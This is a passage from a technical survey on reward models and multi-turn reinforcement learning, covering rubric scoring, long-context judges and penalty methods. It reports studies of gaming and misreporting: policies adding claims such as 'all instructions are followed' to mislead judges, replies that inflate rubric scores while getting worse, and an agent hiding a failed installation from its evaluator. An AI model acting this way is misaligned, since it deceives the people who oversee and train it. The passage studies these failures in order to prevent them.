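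Some methods use checklists but still require the judge to read the conversation history. *CM2* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, has a language model write a checklist for each turn from a finished record, at a cost of about $0.10 per record. During training, the judge receives the checklist and everything that has happened so far. The history helps the judge check items whose answer lies in an earlier tool call, but the judge can still miss details when the input is long.

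### How policies game a rubric

A policy can satisfy a checklist item without doing what the item's author intended. The student's item allows five sentences of 180 tokens each, which would make the answer as long as reply B. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues found that their model had begun adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which misled the judge. They added two items to every rubric, one to check that the reply was free of such artifacts and one to check that it was complete. They report that this solved the problem.

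Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and scientific questions and distinguished two causes of reward hacking: judges that apply the rubric wrongly and rubrics that leave out part of what makes a reply good.

To measure judging errors, a panel of three stronger models checked the items that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

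Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of mistakes, the judge accepted an item with several parts when the reply met only some of them. In 35%, it gave credit for something the reply only implied, and in 29% it accepted a loose match. Splitting an item such as "at most five sentences and no dates" in two would help prevent the first kind of mistake. Mehta and colleagues warn against splitting too far, though, because very small items can reward wrong replies that superficially resemble correct ones. They recommend the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

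A better judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the one trained using the stronger judge. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies improved by 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. A bias towards long replies can't explain the preference for the original model, whose replies were shorter.

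The likely reason is that most items rewarded adding something. Items asking whether a fact, disclaimer or format was present carried 90.2% of the weight, while items about correctness or things to avoid carried 8.6%. During training, the share of items met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly for the second. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational, but the student's five-sentence limit shows how the effect could arise. The limit is a restriction, and a rubric with nine tenths of its weight on added content would push the policy towards reply B.

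*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar trade-off. A measure of how appropriate the answers were fell from 54.1 for an untrained model to 26.0 after ordinary rubric training. A revised method raised it to 36.8, recovering less than half of the loss.

The criticism applies less directly to lists of rules from a conversation. Those lists contain the user's requests, many of which are limits. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics were meant to describe a good answer to a medical or scientific question, which is much harder to write down in full. But a list of the student's rules does not measure whether the answer is true, so a policy trained on it alone would not be rewarded for getting the history right. The list works best alongside a broader judgement of quality, and developers can extend it with penalties written during training.

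### Rubric dropout

Several groups have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately give a judge known biases to observe when a policy starts to exploit them.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) base the reward on a random selection of the rubric's items at each training step. They use the same selection for all replies to one prompt, so the scores remain comparable. This is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one item, such as opening every answer with a summary, from earning a reward every time.

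They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They also regularly had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade replies to separate test questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The table gives the average score from Sonnet late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

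| Share of items dropped | Medical, 8B | Science, 8B | Medical, 4B | Science, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 | 23.2 | 41.6 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 | 23.9 | 47.0 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 | 26.2 | 43.7 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On science, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the items dropped. The peaks were about equally high, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout. Finding the peak requires some signal other than the training reward. Dropping 60% of the items made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none.

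Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken the method. If two items cover the same requirement and each is dropped half the time, both are missing on only a quarter of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar items and dropped them together, which improved results in both domains and at every model size.

None of these experiments involved rules from earlier in a conversation, and dropout may work poorly for such rules. Suppose the student's four-item list gives the five-sentence rule a weight of 3 and every other item a weight of 1. Reply A then scores 4 out of 6 and reply B scores 3. Yang and colleagues always keep at least three items, so dropout would remove one item from this list at random. On average, the rule stays in three out of four steps, and A scores higher. In the remaining step the rule is removed, B meets all three remaining items while A meets only one,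 and the update favours B, the nine-paragraph reply.

Yang and colleagues' analysis shows that dropout adds the most noise when a reply's advantage depends on a single heavily weighted item. That noise is useful if the item is a loophole, but reply A's advantage depends on a single item because the student set a single rule. A developer could apply dropout only to general items about quality, not to explicit user constraints.

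## Training reward models on long inputs

A checklist spares the judge from reading a long history, but a person or another model still has to read that history to write the list. Several groups have tried to train reward models to handle the long input directly. Reliable labels are hard to find, because the models that could supply them often make the same errors on long inputs. If a judge misses the student's five-sentence rule and prefers reply B, training on that label teaches the next model to make the same mistake.

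### Why a higher input limit is not enough

Con-J-Qwen2-7B, the judge that scored 0.8% on Long-RewardBench at 128,000 tokens, accepts at most 32,000 tokens. Tang and colleagues first tried two standard ways of extending that limit to 128,000.

One was YaRN, a form of positional interpolation. Most current language models encode a token's position by rotating parts of its internal representation, by an angle that increases with position. Past 32,000 tokens, Con-J would have to process rotations that never occurred in its training. Positional interpolation scales positions down to the range seen in training. To extend the limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, it divides each position by four, so token 100,000 gets the rotation that token 25,000 used to have. YaRN scales unevenly and barely changes the fastest rotations, which help to encode the order of nearby words.

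The other method was fine-tuning on long inputs. Both methods raised accuracy somewhat on long inputs but lowered it considerably on RewardBench's short prompts. The researchers also found what they call a strong length-induced bias at 128K tokens. They show these results in plots but don't give a table.

The comparison may be unfair to long fine-tuning. The paper's main text cites a method that trains on long instruction data, but its appendix describes zero-padding or truncating ordinary examples to the target length. Padding adds length but no content, so it can't teach the judge to find a clause in a contract.

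*LOGO* (Tang, Sun et al., 2024) suggests a more general reason why fine-tuning on long inputs achieves little. The usual loss covers every token, including the context, so if a judge reads 128,000 tokens and writes a 300-token verdict, the verdict accounts for about 0.2% of the loss. *LOGO* also found that long-context language models differed little in how well their attention located the relevant facts, but a lot in how well they used those facts in their answers. However, a later attention analysis in *LongRM* found that critical tokens received too little attention.

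### Labelling the short version and training on the long one

Tang and colleagues designed a recipe that produces each label from a short text and then uses it to train on a long one. Suppose a user uploads a 300-page contract and asks how much notice a tenant must give. The correct answer is 60 days. The recipe has five steps:

1. Weaker models write replies from long prompts that mix the relevant passages with distracting text. Some replies give 60 days and others 30.
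2. The researchers keep the passages that decide the question, perhaps two pages, and set the rest aside.
3. A stronger model reads those pages, the question, the correct answer and a reply. It writes an analysis and a score from 0 to 10.
4. The researchers put the other pages back until the input reaches its target length.
5. The judge learns to write the same analysis and score from the full-length input.

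The strong model therefore never has to find the notice clause among 300 pages. Its labels can still be wrong, but for reasons other than input length. It also gets a detailed scoring guide that the trained judge doesn't get. For faithfulness, which measures whether a reply agrees with the context, the guide describes six levels, from ignoring the key passages to analysing all of them correctly.

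The recipe depends on knowing which passages matter. In most of the training tasks, the researchers know because the source data marks the relevant clues or because they inserted the decisive text themselves. For summaries, they put tags around the relevant part and tell the judge to ignore everything else. A judge can do well on such examples without learning to recognise an unmarked instruction.

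In a real conversation, a program would have to choose the passages. For its own training data, *LOGO* simply counted the names of people, places and other entities that each passage shares with the question. The rule "Answer in at most five sentences" shares none with a question about the Roman Republic. If the program dropped the rule, the strong model would probably prefer reply B. The fourth step would then put the rule back into the input with a label that contradicts it, which would train the judge to ignore the rule.

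### Training the verdict to agree with its explanation

After fine-tuning, Tang and colleagues trained the judge on pairs of good and bad judgments. Each judgment contains an explanation and a verdict, and is good only if the two agree with each other and with the preferred label. This training addresses outputs in which the explanation favours reply A but the verdict names B.

Write q for the question, c for the context, R for the candidate replies and π for the judge in training. The average log-probability that the judge gives to each token of a judgment is:

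s(J) = log π(J | q, c, R) / (number of tokens in J)

With one good judgment J_good and V bad ones, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( β · [s(J_good) − average of s(J_bad) over the V bad judgments] − γ )

The loss falls as the good judgment becomes more probable than the bad ones. Dividing by the number of tokens prevents a judgment from scoring lower because it's longer. The margin γ requires the good judgment to score clearly higher, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in score.

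The researchers used two bad judgments per example and set β = 2.5 and γ = 0.5. Suppose the judge gives the good judgment an average log-probability of −0.9 and the bad ones −1.0 and −1.2. The bad ones average −1.1, so the good judgment leads by 0.2. The expression inside σ is then 2.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0, and the loss is 0.69. If training widens the lead to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.31.

The paper's main text gives β = 0.5 and γ = 2.5, apparently swapping the two values. With those settings, the lead would have to reach 5 just to bring the loss down to 0.69, so each token of the good judgment would have to be, on average, about 148 times as probable as a token of a bad one.

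The loss comes from *LOGO*, which adapted it from an earlier method called SimPO. Ordinary DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself, but SimPO doesn't need the copy, which leaves more memory for long inputs. No reliable tool existed to detect a particular kind of error in long contexts, so *LOGO* added several bad outputs per example to try to move the model away from a range of errors at once. A small extra term directly raises the probability of the good output, to limit drift from what the model learned in fine-tuning.

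### The score-consistency vote

The good and bad judgments come from a vote among several strong reward models. Each model scores the two replies separately and explains each score. Separate scoring ties each explanation to the merits of one reply and avoids order effects.

Suppose five models score the contract replies. Three give the 60-day reply an 8 and the 30-day reply a 3, while the other two give the 60-day reply a 4 and the 30-day reply a 9. The majority favours the 60-day reply, so an explanation from one of those three models becomes the good judgment, and the explanations from the other two become the bad judgments. Tang and colleagues discard cases without a clear consensus and use a ranking of the models to break ties.

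A majority vote among models removes errors only when the models make different ones. If five models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right 84% of the time. If they all failed on the same examples, the majority would be right only 70% of the time, and the consensus would look just as strong.

Long inputs could cause such shared errors if the voters read the full context, bringing back the errors that the short-version labels were meant to avoid. In the formula for the vote, the voters' input is c, the paper's symbol for the full-length context. According to the appendix, however, the data reuses the construction from the fine-tuning stage, where the strong models read only the decisive passages. No experiment in the paper compares voting on the full context with voting on those passages.

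### What the training achieved

Training used 3.75 billion tokens, 2.43 billion in the fine-tuning stage and 1.32 billion in the preference stage. Each model took at most 36 hours to train on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. The compute was modest partly because the fine-tuning mix had only 11,500 examples. The preference stage added 6,300 examples from the same kinds of task, plus 80,000 ordinary short preference pairs to protect accuracy on short inputs.

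The table shows accuracy in percent before and after both stages. The overall score covers all of Long-RewardBench, and the 128K score covers pairs only.

| Judge | Overall, before | Overall, after | 128K, before | 128K, after | RewardBench, before | RewardBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 27.5 | 43.7 | 0.8 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 43.9 | 25.2 | 87.0 | 81.5 | 78.1 |
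| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0 | 40.5 | 49.6 | 80.9 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| Selene-Mini-8B | 32.8 | 37.8 | 57.0 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 82.4 |

After training, Con-J and Qwen3-8B score higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (40.9%) and Qwen2.5-72B (42.7%). But guessing would average 43.4%, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how well the trained judges read. Their accuracy on pairs is more informative. Weighted by the number of pairs in each area, it rises from 40% to 59% for Con-J and from 41% to 61% for Qwen3-8B, clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. Both still rank sets of two, three or four replies worse than chance.

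Much of the gain probably comes from Con-J producing readable verdicts more often. Its accuracy hardly changes at 4K and 8K tokens, where the original model could usually answer. At 32K, accuracy rises from 16.8% to 48.2%, but a judge that had learned only to produce readable verdicts could match that by guessing. The 73.9% accuracy at 128K is too high for guessing, but the pairs at that length are probably easier.

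Roughly two thirds of each judge's overall gain comes from fine-tuning alone, and the rest comes from the preference stage. Tang and colleagues don't test the procedure with labels from the full text, or with a single scorer in place of the vote, so their results show that the whole procedure helps but not that labelling the short version is the reason.

Qwen3-8B loses 3.4 points on RewardBench, mostly on reasoning and difficult chat questions. The paper suggests this is because the model already scored highly and is sensitive to changes in the type of training data. A high starting score can't be the whole explanation, because Con-J started higher and lost only 0.1 points.

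### Scalar models and the choice of training data

Tang and colleagues trained two scalar models on the same kind of data with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 50.5% for GRM-Llama3-8B and from 50.1% to 52.4% for Skywork-Reward-V2. Skywork-Reward-V2's accuracy on pairs stayed at 72%, so its whole gain came from the ranking tasks.

The paper's table contains many losses, although the paper reports improvement on every task. Skywork-Reward-V2 gained 9.6 points on questions about documents and lost 7 on summaries. GRM gained 17.5 on summaries and lost 3.7 on questions about documents. Both lost more than 7 points on safety. Even without the extra training, Skywork-Reward-V2 is more accurate on pairs than any of the four trained judges. A developer who needs only a score for long documents would therefore do better to start with a strong scalar model than to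 retrain one of these judges.

A separate experiment tested whether a better judge leads to better training data. A language model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, a judge chose the better answer in each pair, and the model then trained on the chosen answers. The table gives the model's average score on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks.

| Language model | No extra training | Answers chosen by the original judge | Answers chosen by the retrained judge |
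|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.97 | 34.56 | 35.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.81 | 37.54 | 38.01 |

Con-J chose the answers for Llama, and Qwen3-8B judged its own answers. The retrained judges did better by 1.3 and 0.5 points. These gains are small, and there were no repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance, nor a comparison with choosing between the two answers at random. The training software accepted at most 65,536 tokens, but the examples ranged from 32,000 to 128,000, so it must have cut or dropped some of them.

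Neither Long-RewardBench nor LongBench tests long conversations between a user and an assistant. The training mix includes some chat examples, but a judge could achieve every gain described above without applying an instruction from an earlier turn.

### LongReward and scoring in pieces

An alternative is to leave the judge untrained and divide its work into parts that it can do reliably. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LongReward*, had the language model GLM-4 give each reply four scores from 0 to 10, whose average is the reward:

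| Score | What GLM-4 assesses | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Whether the reply meets the request | Question and reply |
| Logicality | Whether the reply contradicts itself or reasons badly | Question and reply |
| Faithfulness | Whether the document supports each statement | Each statement and the five most relevant passages |
| Completeness | Whether the reply covers the relevant points | Notes taken from every part of the document |

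For faithfulness, GLM-4 splits the reply into statements, and a search tool retrieves five passages of 128 tokens for each. A statement earns a_i = 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. With n statements:

faithfulness = 10 × (a_1 + … + a_n) / n

To judge completeness, GLM-4 reads the document in sections of 4,096 tokens and notes whatever is relevant to the question. It then compares the reply with the combined notes. Because it never has to read the whole document at once, the labels avoid many errors that come from long inputs. They can still be wrong if the search tool misses a passage or the notes leave out a fact that matters only in combination with another section.

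The researchers compared the method with their own ratings of 464 pairs of replies to questions about long documents:

| Method | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward model that reads only the question and reply | 58.3 |
| GLM-4 comparing the replies with the whole document | 57.1 |
| LongReward | 66.2 |
| LongReward without helpfulness | 63.1 |
| LongReward without logicality | 62.3 |
| LongReward without faithfulness | 57.8 |
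| LongReward without completeness | 57.8 |

The judge that received the whole document did no better than a reward model that received none of it. LongReward's lead comes mainly from the two scores that use the document, since removing either one lowers its accuracy to the level of the simpler methods. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the differences among the four lowest results could easily be due to chance.

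Zhang and colleagues then used the method to train policies. Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B each wrote ten answers per prompt, based on documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers used DPO to train each model on its answers with the highest and lowest rewards. Average scores on long-document tasks rose by 4.9 points for Llama and 5.5 for GLM. With rewards from the model that ignored the document, they rose by 1.2 and 3.3 points, so GLM achieved more than half of its gain even when the reward model ignored the document.

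Two of the authors also compared answers from Llama before and after training, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained version on 54% of 50 questions and the original on 8%. Both knew the benchmark well and used the method's scoring principles, so people with other priorities might agree less with their choices.

The method would probably choose the wrong reply for the student. Helpfulness is judged on the latest question without the history, so the five-sentence rule can't affect it. Completeness would favour reply B, which covers more points. The notes might include the rule, but only if GLM-4 treated an instruction about length as relevant to a question about the Roman Republic. After training, the policies' answers also contained about 50% more factual statements (32.9 instead of 21.8 for Llama), which suits a question about a long document but not a user who asked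 for a short answer.

A developer could adapt the method by giving the helpfulness judge a list of standing instructions. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on conversations, and they leave long-running dialogues and agent tasks to future work. Another obstacle is that scoring a single answer takes tens of calls to the judge.

### LRBench and Judge-R1

Judge-R1 also searches repeatedly for evidence. Zhao and colleagues developed it alongside their benchmark LRBench, using reinforcement learning to train it to search in several rounds so that later searches can build on what earlier ones found. In the paper's description, "multi-turn" refers to these rounds of search, not to conversation turns.

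The labels in LRBench mark violations of six principles: logical correctness, factual consistency, fairness, groundedness (support from the evidence), helpfulness and harmlessness. They identify what is wrong with a piece of reasoning, not only which final answer is better. This gives training a more precise target, because a judge that rejects a sound medical argument for a made-up reason would pick the better answer in a preference pair only by luck.

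Zhao and colleagues report that Judge-R1 outperformed judges that work in a single turn in every domain and on every principle. The comparison combines the effects of training and search, so it does not show how much a judge would gain from search alone. They also argue that human annotators can miss subtle flaws in long chains of reasoning. Human labels may therefore also contain errors on long inputs, although a person could easily find the rule in the student's first message.

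A judge that searches a conversation would need to look for things that the last question doesn't mention. For example, a search for "instructions about length or format" would find an earlier rule about either. Reinforcement learning could encourage such searches if enough training examples depended on them. Cases from medicine, law and peer review don't test whether Judge-R1 has learned to search this way.

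### Training data made from conversations

Among these training methods, *MUSIC* is closest to the student's case because Li and colleagues both trained and tested a scalar reward model on conversations. Its labels come from hidden changes to the user's messages. Each poor answer was a good answer to a slightly different request that was left out of the conversation.

No judge has to read a long conversation to produce these labels, so the labels can't contain a judge's reading errors. They can still be wrong if an answer to the altered request also suits the original one. Adding the pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench from 85.7% to 87.2%, with the largest gain on reasoning, so training on conversations did not reduce accuracy on short inputs. But the conversations were short, and ranking them does not require applying an instruction from an earlier turn.

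In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a reward model on whole multi-turn spoken conversations. The model predicted preferences more accurately than general audio models, but they trained it to judge emotion, intonation and natural-sounding speech, which are often audible within a single turn.

Long histories can be produced more cheaply with the method that *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) used to train policies. GPT-4.1 takes an ordinary request, such as "Why did the Roman Republic collapse?", and writes related questions or paraphrases, each independently of the others. The researchers place these before the original request and generate answers to them, producing a conversation with two to eight user messages. Because the original request stays at the end, any existing preference pair for it remains usable.

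For their own preference pairs, the researchers labelled a stronger model's reply as better than a weaker model's, for example GPT-4.1's over GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Again, no judge had to read the history. The risk is that a reward model trained on such pairs would learn to recognise GPT-4.1's style.

The data helped policies. Graf and colleagues compared a model's reply to a request at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request alone. A win rate below 50% for the reply in conversation means the conversation made the model's replies worse. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on 10,000 synthetic conversations raised this rate from 30.1% to 42.9%. Adding 20,000 conversations, including some in which a model played the user, to its DPO data raised the rate from 35.0% to 44.2%. Fine-tuning also lowered scores on tests of instruction following and general knowledge by about five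 points each, while DPO hardly affected them.

These results don't show that training on this data would improve a reward model. GPT-4.1 adds the earlier messages without changing which reply is better, and the last request always makes sense without them, so a reward model could fit every label while ignoring the history. Training on many such pairs might help it handle irrelevant turns, but wouldn't teach it to find relevant ones.

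A developer could create history-dependent pairs by putting opposite length instructions in the first message of two copies of a synthetic conversation, as in the edited-history test. Reply A would then be better in one copy and reply B in the other. The labels would follow from the instructions and the length of each reply, so a judge's reading errors could not affect them. The earlier answers would have to fit both instructions or vary independently of them, because otherwise a reward model could infer the label from their length.

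Such pairs would be easy to make at any length, and they could be used to both test and train the same ability. Ordinary training on them might not be enough, since ordinary training on similar pairs from Mao and colleagues did not make a reward model use the prompt.

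## How multi-turn reinforcement learning exploits these weaknesses

When a reward model only ranks finished replies, each mistake affects one pair. Policy training multiplies the effect because the policy writes many replies to each conversation and shifts towards the kind that scores higher.

### One rollout and its average score

Multi-turn training starts from a stored conversation, such as the student's up to the question about the Roman Republic. The policy replies, a second language model plays the student and writes the next message, and the policy replies again. Each continuation of this kind is a rollout. Baldo and colleagues stop a rollout after at most four policy replies. If y_k is the k-th reply and h_k is everything before it, a rollout with K replies earns:

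R = [r(h_1, y_1) + r(h_2, y_2) + … + r(h_K, y_K)] / K

The policy produces a group of rollouts from the same starting conversation. Each rollout gets a single advantage, which the update applies to every token of every policy reply in the rollout.

Averaging weakens the signal about any single reply. If the third of four replies breaks the student's rule and loses one point, the rollout's reward falls by only 0.25, and the update makes all four replies less likely, including the three that kept the rule. These side effects tend to cancel over many rollouts, but the policy needs more data to learn which reply lowered the reward.

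Multi-turn training also uses a part of the score that preference data don't determine. A Bradley-Terry model can add any constant to all its scores for one history without changing its predicted preferences. This constant cancels only between replies to the same history, and in a multi-turn group only the first replies share a history. By the second reply, each rollout has its own history, so the constants differ and affect the advantages. A policy could therefore gain by steering the conversation towards histories in which every reply scores well, for example by getting the user to thank it. The constants are probably not pure noise, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a reward model's average score for a prompt has some correlation with human ratings. But the training pairs contain no comparison that would correct the constants.

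### Why a rule outside the window earns nothing

Suppose the reward model receives only the reply and the last w tokens of the history. Write last(h) for those tokens. Then for any two histories h and h′:

if last(h) = last(h′), then r(h, y) = r(h′, y) for every reply y

Suppose we copy the student's conversation but remove the rule from the first message. If that message is outside the reward model's window, any set of replies gets the same scores in both conversations, and so the same advantages and the same highest-scoring reply. The policy reads the whole conversation and could answer the two versions differently, but doing so can't increase its reward.

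On its own, this only removes the reward for keeping the rule. If the reward model happened to score short answers higher, the policy would keep following the student's rule. Training favours breaking the rule when replies that break it score higher. The invented numbers below show this for four sampled replies. In the middle columns, the reward model can't see the rule. In the last two, it sees the rule and takes 1.5 points off any reply that breaks it.

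| Reply | Keeps the rule | Score without the rule | Advantage | Score with the rule | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: four sentences | yes | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | +0.25 |
| C: five sentences with dates | yes | 1.3 | −0.2 | 1.3 | +0.55 |
| D: three paragraphs | no | 1.7 | +0.2 | 0.2 | −0.55 |
| B: nine paragraphs | no | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

When truncation removes the rule from the reward model's input, the average reward is 1.5, and the update favours both replies that break the rule. When the rule is included, the average is 0.75 and every advantage changes sign. A reward model that receives the full history but does not apply the rule would also produce the values in the middle columns, so it would train the policy in the same way as truncation does.

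Many training methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which slows this shift. In the simplest case, where all rule-breaking replies lead all rule-keeping ones by δ points and the penalty has strength β, the best policy under the combined objective has:

odds of breaking the rule = starting odds × e^(δ/β)

In the table, replies that break the rule score 0.7 points higher on average than replies that follow it. If the starting policy breaks the rule 10% of the time, that rate can rise to 23% under a penalty with β = 0.7, and to 79% with β = 0.2. With no score gap (δ = 0), the rate stays at 10%, so a policy that already follows the rule can continue to do so without being rewarded for it.

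In a multi-turn rollout, a policy that learns to write longer replies pushes early instructions out of the reward model's input sooner. If the window is 3,500 tokens and answers are 120 tokens, the student's first message stays in it for the first 23 messages. If the answers grow to 900 tokens, it drops out after the fourth message.

The simulated user can counteract this if the model playing the student reads the whole conversation. It might complain that an answer was too long, which would put the rule back into the window. But the long answer has already been scored by then, so the complaint can lower the rollout's reward only through the scores of later replies, and there are none after the rollout's last reply.

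### Evaluators with a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves a related result about human evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does. The evaluators form a belief about the part they can't see and prefer whichever behaviour has the higher expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF then trains the policy to maximise how good its behaviour looks to them, even where this differs from how good it is.

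The gap between the two can go in either direction. For overestimation, the paper defines:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent value − true value)

Underestimation error is the reverse. The theorem compares a policy that looks best but isn't with a truly best policy that looks worse. If the same events always produce the same observations, the first policy has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, it looks better than the truly best policy and causes more overestimation. In overjustification, it causes less underestimation than the truly best policy but achieves less true value.

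Lang and colleagues illustrate both with an agent that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, and if the evaluator thinks this is unlikely, the agent gets the best evaluation by hiding a failed installation. In another case, a successful installation leaves no message. If the evaluator tends to take the missing message as a sign that the agent skipped the step, the agent does better by producing a long log, even though the evaluator would rather not read one.

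The table above fits the definition of deceptive inflation if its scores with the rule are the true values. The best reply is then C, whose true and apparent scores are both 1.3. A policy that always wrote B would appear to earn 2.0 but actually earn 0.5, an overestimation of 1.5. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. A policy would show overjustification if it used one of its five sentences to restate the student's rule so that the reward model could detect that it was obeying.

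Lang and colleagues' theorem does not directly cover truncated reward models. In their setting, evaluators judge from a partial view, but an annotator may read the student's whole conversation before software cuts it for the reward model. The effect is similar because the reward model learns an average over all the conversations that could have come before the window. However, it averages people's choices instead of their estimates of value.

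The researchers also tried to fix this by accounting for the evaluator's limited view when learning the reward. In small simulated tasks, this produced the best policy in three of four cases. It failed in the fourth because the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information to identify the true values. A reward model that never receives the student's rule has the same problem.

### Counselling replies that score higher and get worse

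Baldo and colleagues' experiments in clinical counselling provide the most detailed evidence on multi-turn training. Their Bradley-Terry reward model was trained on about 30,000 examples of clinical psychologists' preferences. They trained the policy, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, for 200 steps on a private collection of 10,000 conversation samples. In the main experiment, the policy wrote one reply to each conversation, and the reward model scored that reply.

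The researchers measured quality separately with MindEval, in which the policy counsels 50 simulated patients for ten turns each and a judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The table compares ordinary training with Dynalize, their method of adding penalties during training.

| Training | MindEval, best checkpoint | MindEval, steps 150–200 | MindEval, step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
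|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, its reward model score rose throughout training, while its MindEval score peaked and then fell. Half of that fall came from the criterion for natural language without repeated or formulaic phrasing, which dropped from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training. Clinical accuracy fell by only 0.12, so the policy had mainly become repetitive.

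The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such opening does no harm, and a reward model that scores each reply separately cannot detect that most other replies start the same way. A similar collapse occurred in creative writing, where almost every story from the final policy contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The counselling policy did use the conversation history. In a published example, a patient whose grandfather is ill says that all he can do is pray. The policy trained on the reward model alone opens with "Okay", restates the grandfather's health and an event coming up on Thursday, and ends by offering two ways to continue. The policy trained with penalties asks what the patient prays about. The first reply is longer and draws on more of the history, but mostly repeats it back to the patient.

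### Writing penalties during training

Dynalize adds a second source of reward. Every five training steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies with their scores. It looks for flaws in the replies that scored above their group's average, because training is about to reinforce those replies, and writes at most one new penalty. The penalty must describe a flaw that appears in replies to at least two different conversations and that a judge can recognise from one reply and its conversation. A further check discards duplicates of existing penalties.

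A smaller model then checks every new reply against the active list, and the reward becomes:

reward = r(h, y) − 0.5 × (number of active penalties the reply triggers)

A penalty stays active until no sampled reply triggers it. The counselling run produced 20 penalties for faults such as asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length, or explaining a technique nobody asked about. By the end, more than 90% of replies from the policy trained without penalties had at least one of these faults, and the average reply had more than four. With penalties, the average was below two.

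GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and served as MindEval's judge, so it might have favoured replies that matched its own criticisms. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same conversations. Both also gave the policy trained with penalties higher scores late in training, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2.

The method reacts only to faults that have already spread. The "Okay" habit grew at the same rate in both runs until a penalty explicitly covered it. A forgotten instruction would also be hard to catch, because GLM 5.2 would have to identify the student's rule in a long history, find other conversations in which the policy broke a different early rule, and describe the common fault. None of the published counselling penalties addresses breaking a user's earlier instruction.

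### The same decline with several turns

Baldo and colleagues expected that multi-turn training might help, because the reward model would then read the policy's own earlier replies. For example, a fourth "Okay" in a row might lower the score even if the first did not.

A repeat of the counselling experiment, using rollouts of up to four replies and a simulated patient, showed the same pattern: MindEval scores rose at first, then fell while the reward kept climbing. With penalties, MindEval scores stayed high. The paper gives these results only as curves, so there is no figure for the decline to compare with the single-turn run.

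Some faults carried over, including stacked questions and questions that offer a fixed choice of answers. The multi-turn run produced 13 penalties, and several concern the conversation itself:

- replies that don't follow from the patient's last message
- long recitals of details the patient has already given
- comments about where the conversation is heading
- a routine closing question, such as whether the patient wants to discuss anything else

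None of the 13 covers casual openings such as "Okay", which had their own penalty in the single-turn run. This would fit with the reward model penalising the repetition once it could read it. But the paper doesn't report how often multi-turn replies began with "Okay", and GLM 5.2 may have missed the pattern.

It isn't clear why the decline occurred even though the reward model could read the earlier replies. Its training conversations may have contained few histories as repetitive as the ones the policy created, and so given it little chance to learn that the fourth repetition is worse than the first. Nothing in the paper suggests that the conversations were truncated, so the reward model appears to have misjudged histories it could read.

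Here, each penalty also applied only once per rollout, however many replies triggered it. Suppose a habit adds 0.6 points to the score of each reply that contains it, and a penalty of 0.5 is subtracted from the rollout's average score. In a rollout of four replies, using the habit once raises the average by 0.15, for a net loss of 0.35. Using it in all four raises the average by 0.6, for a net gain of 0.1. A habit that raises scores enough could therefore persist by appearing in every reply, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to encourage.

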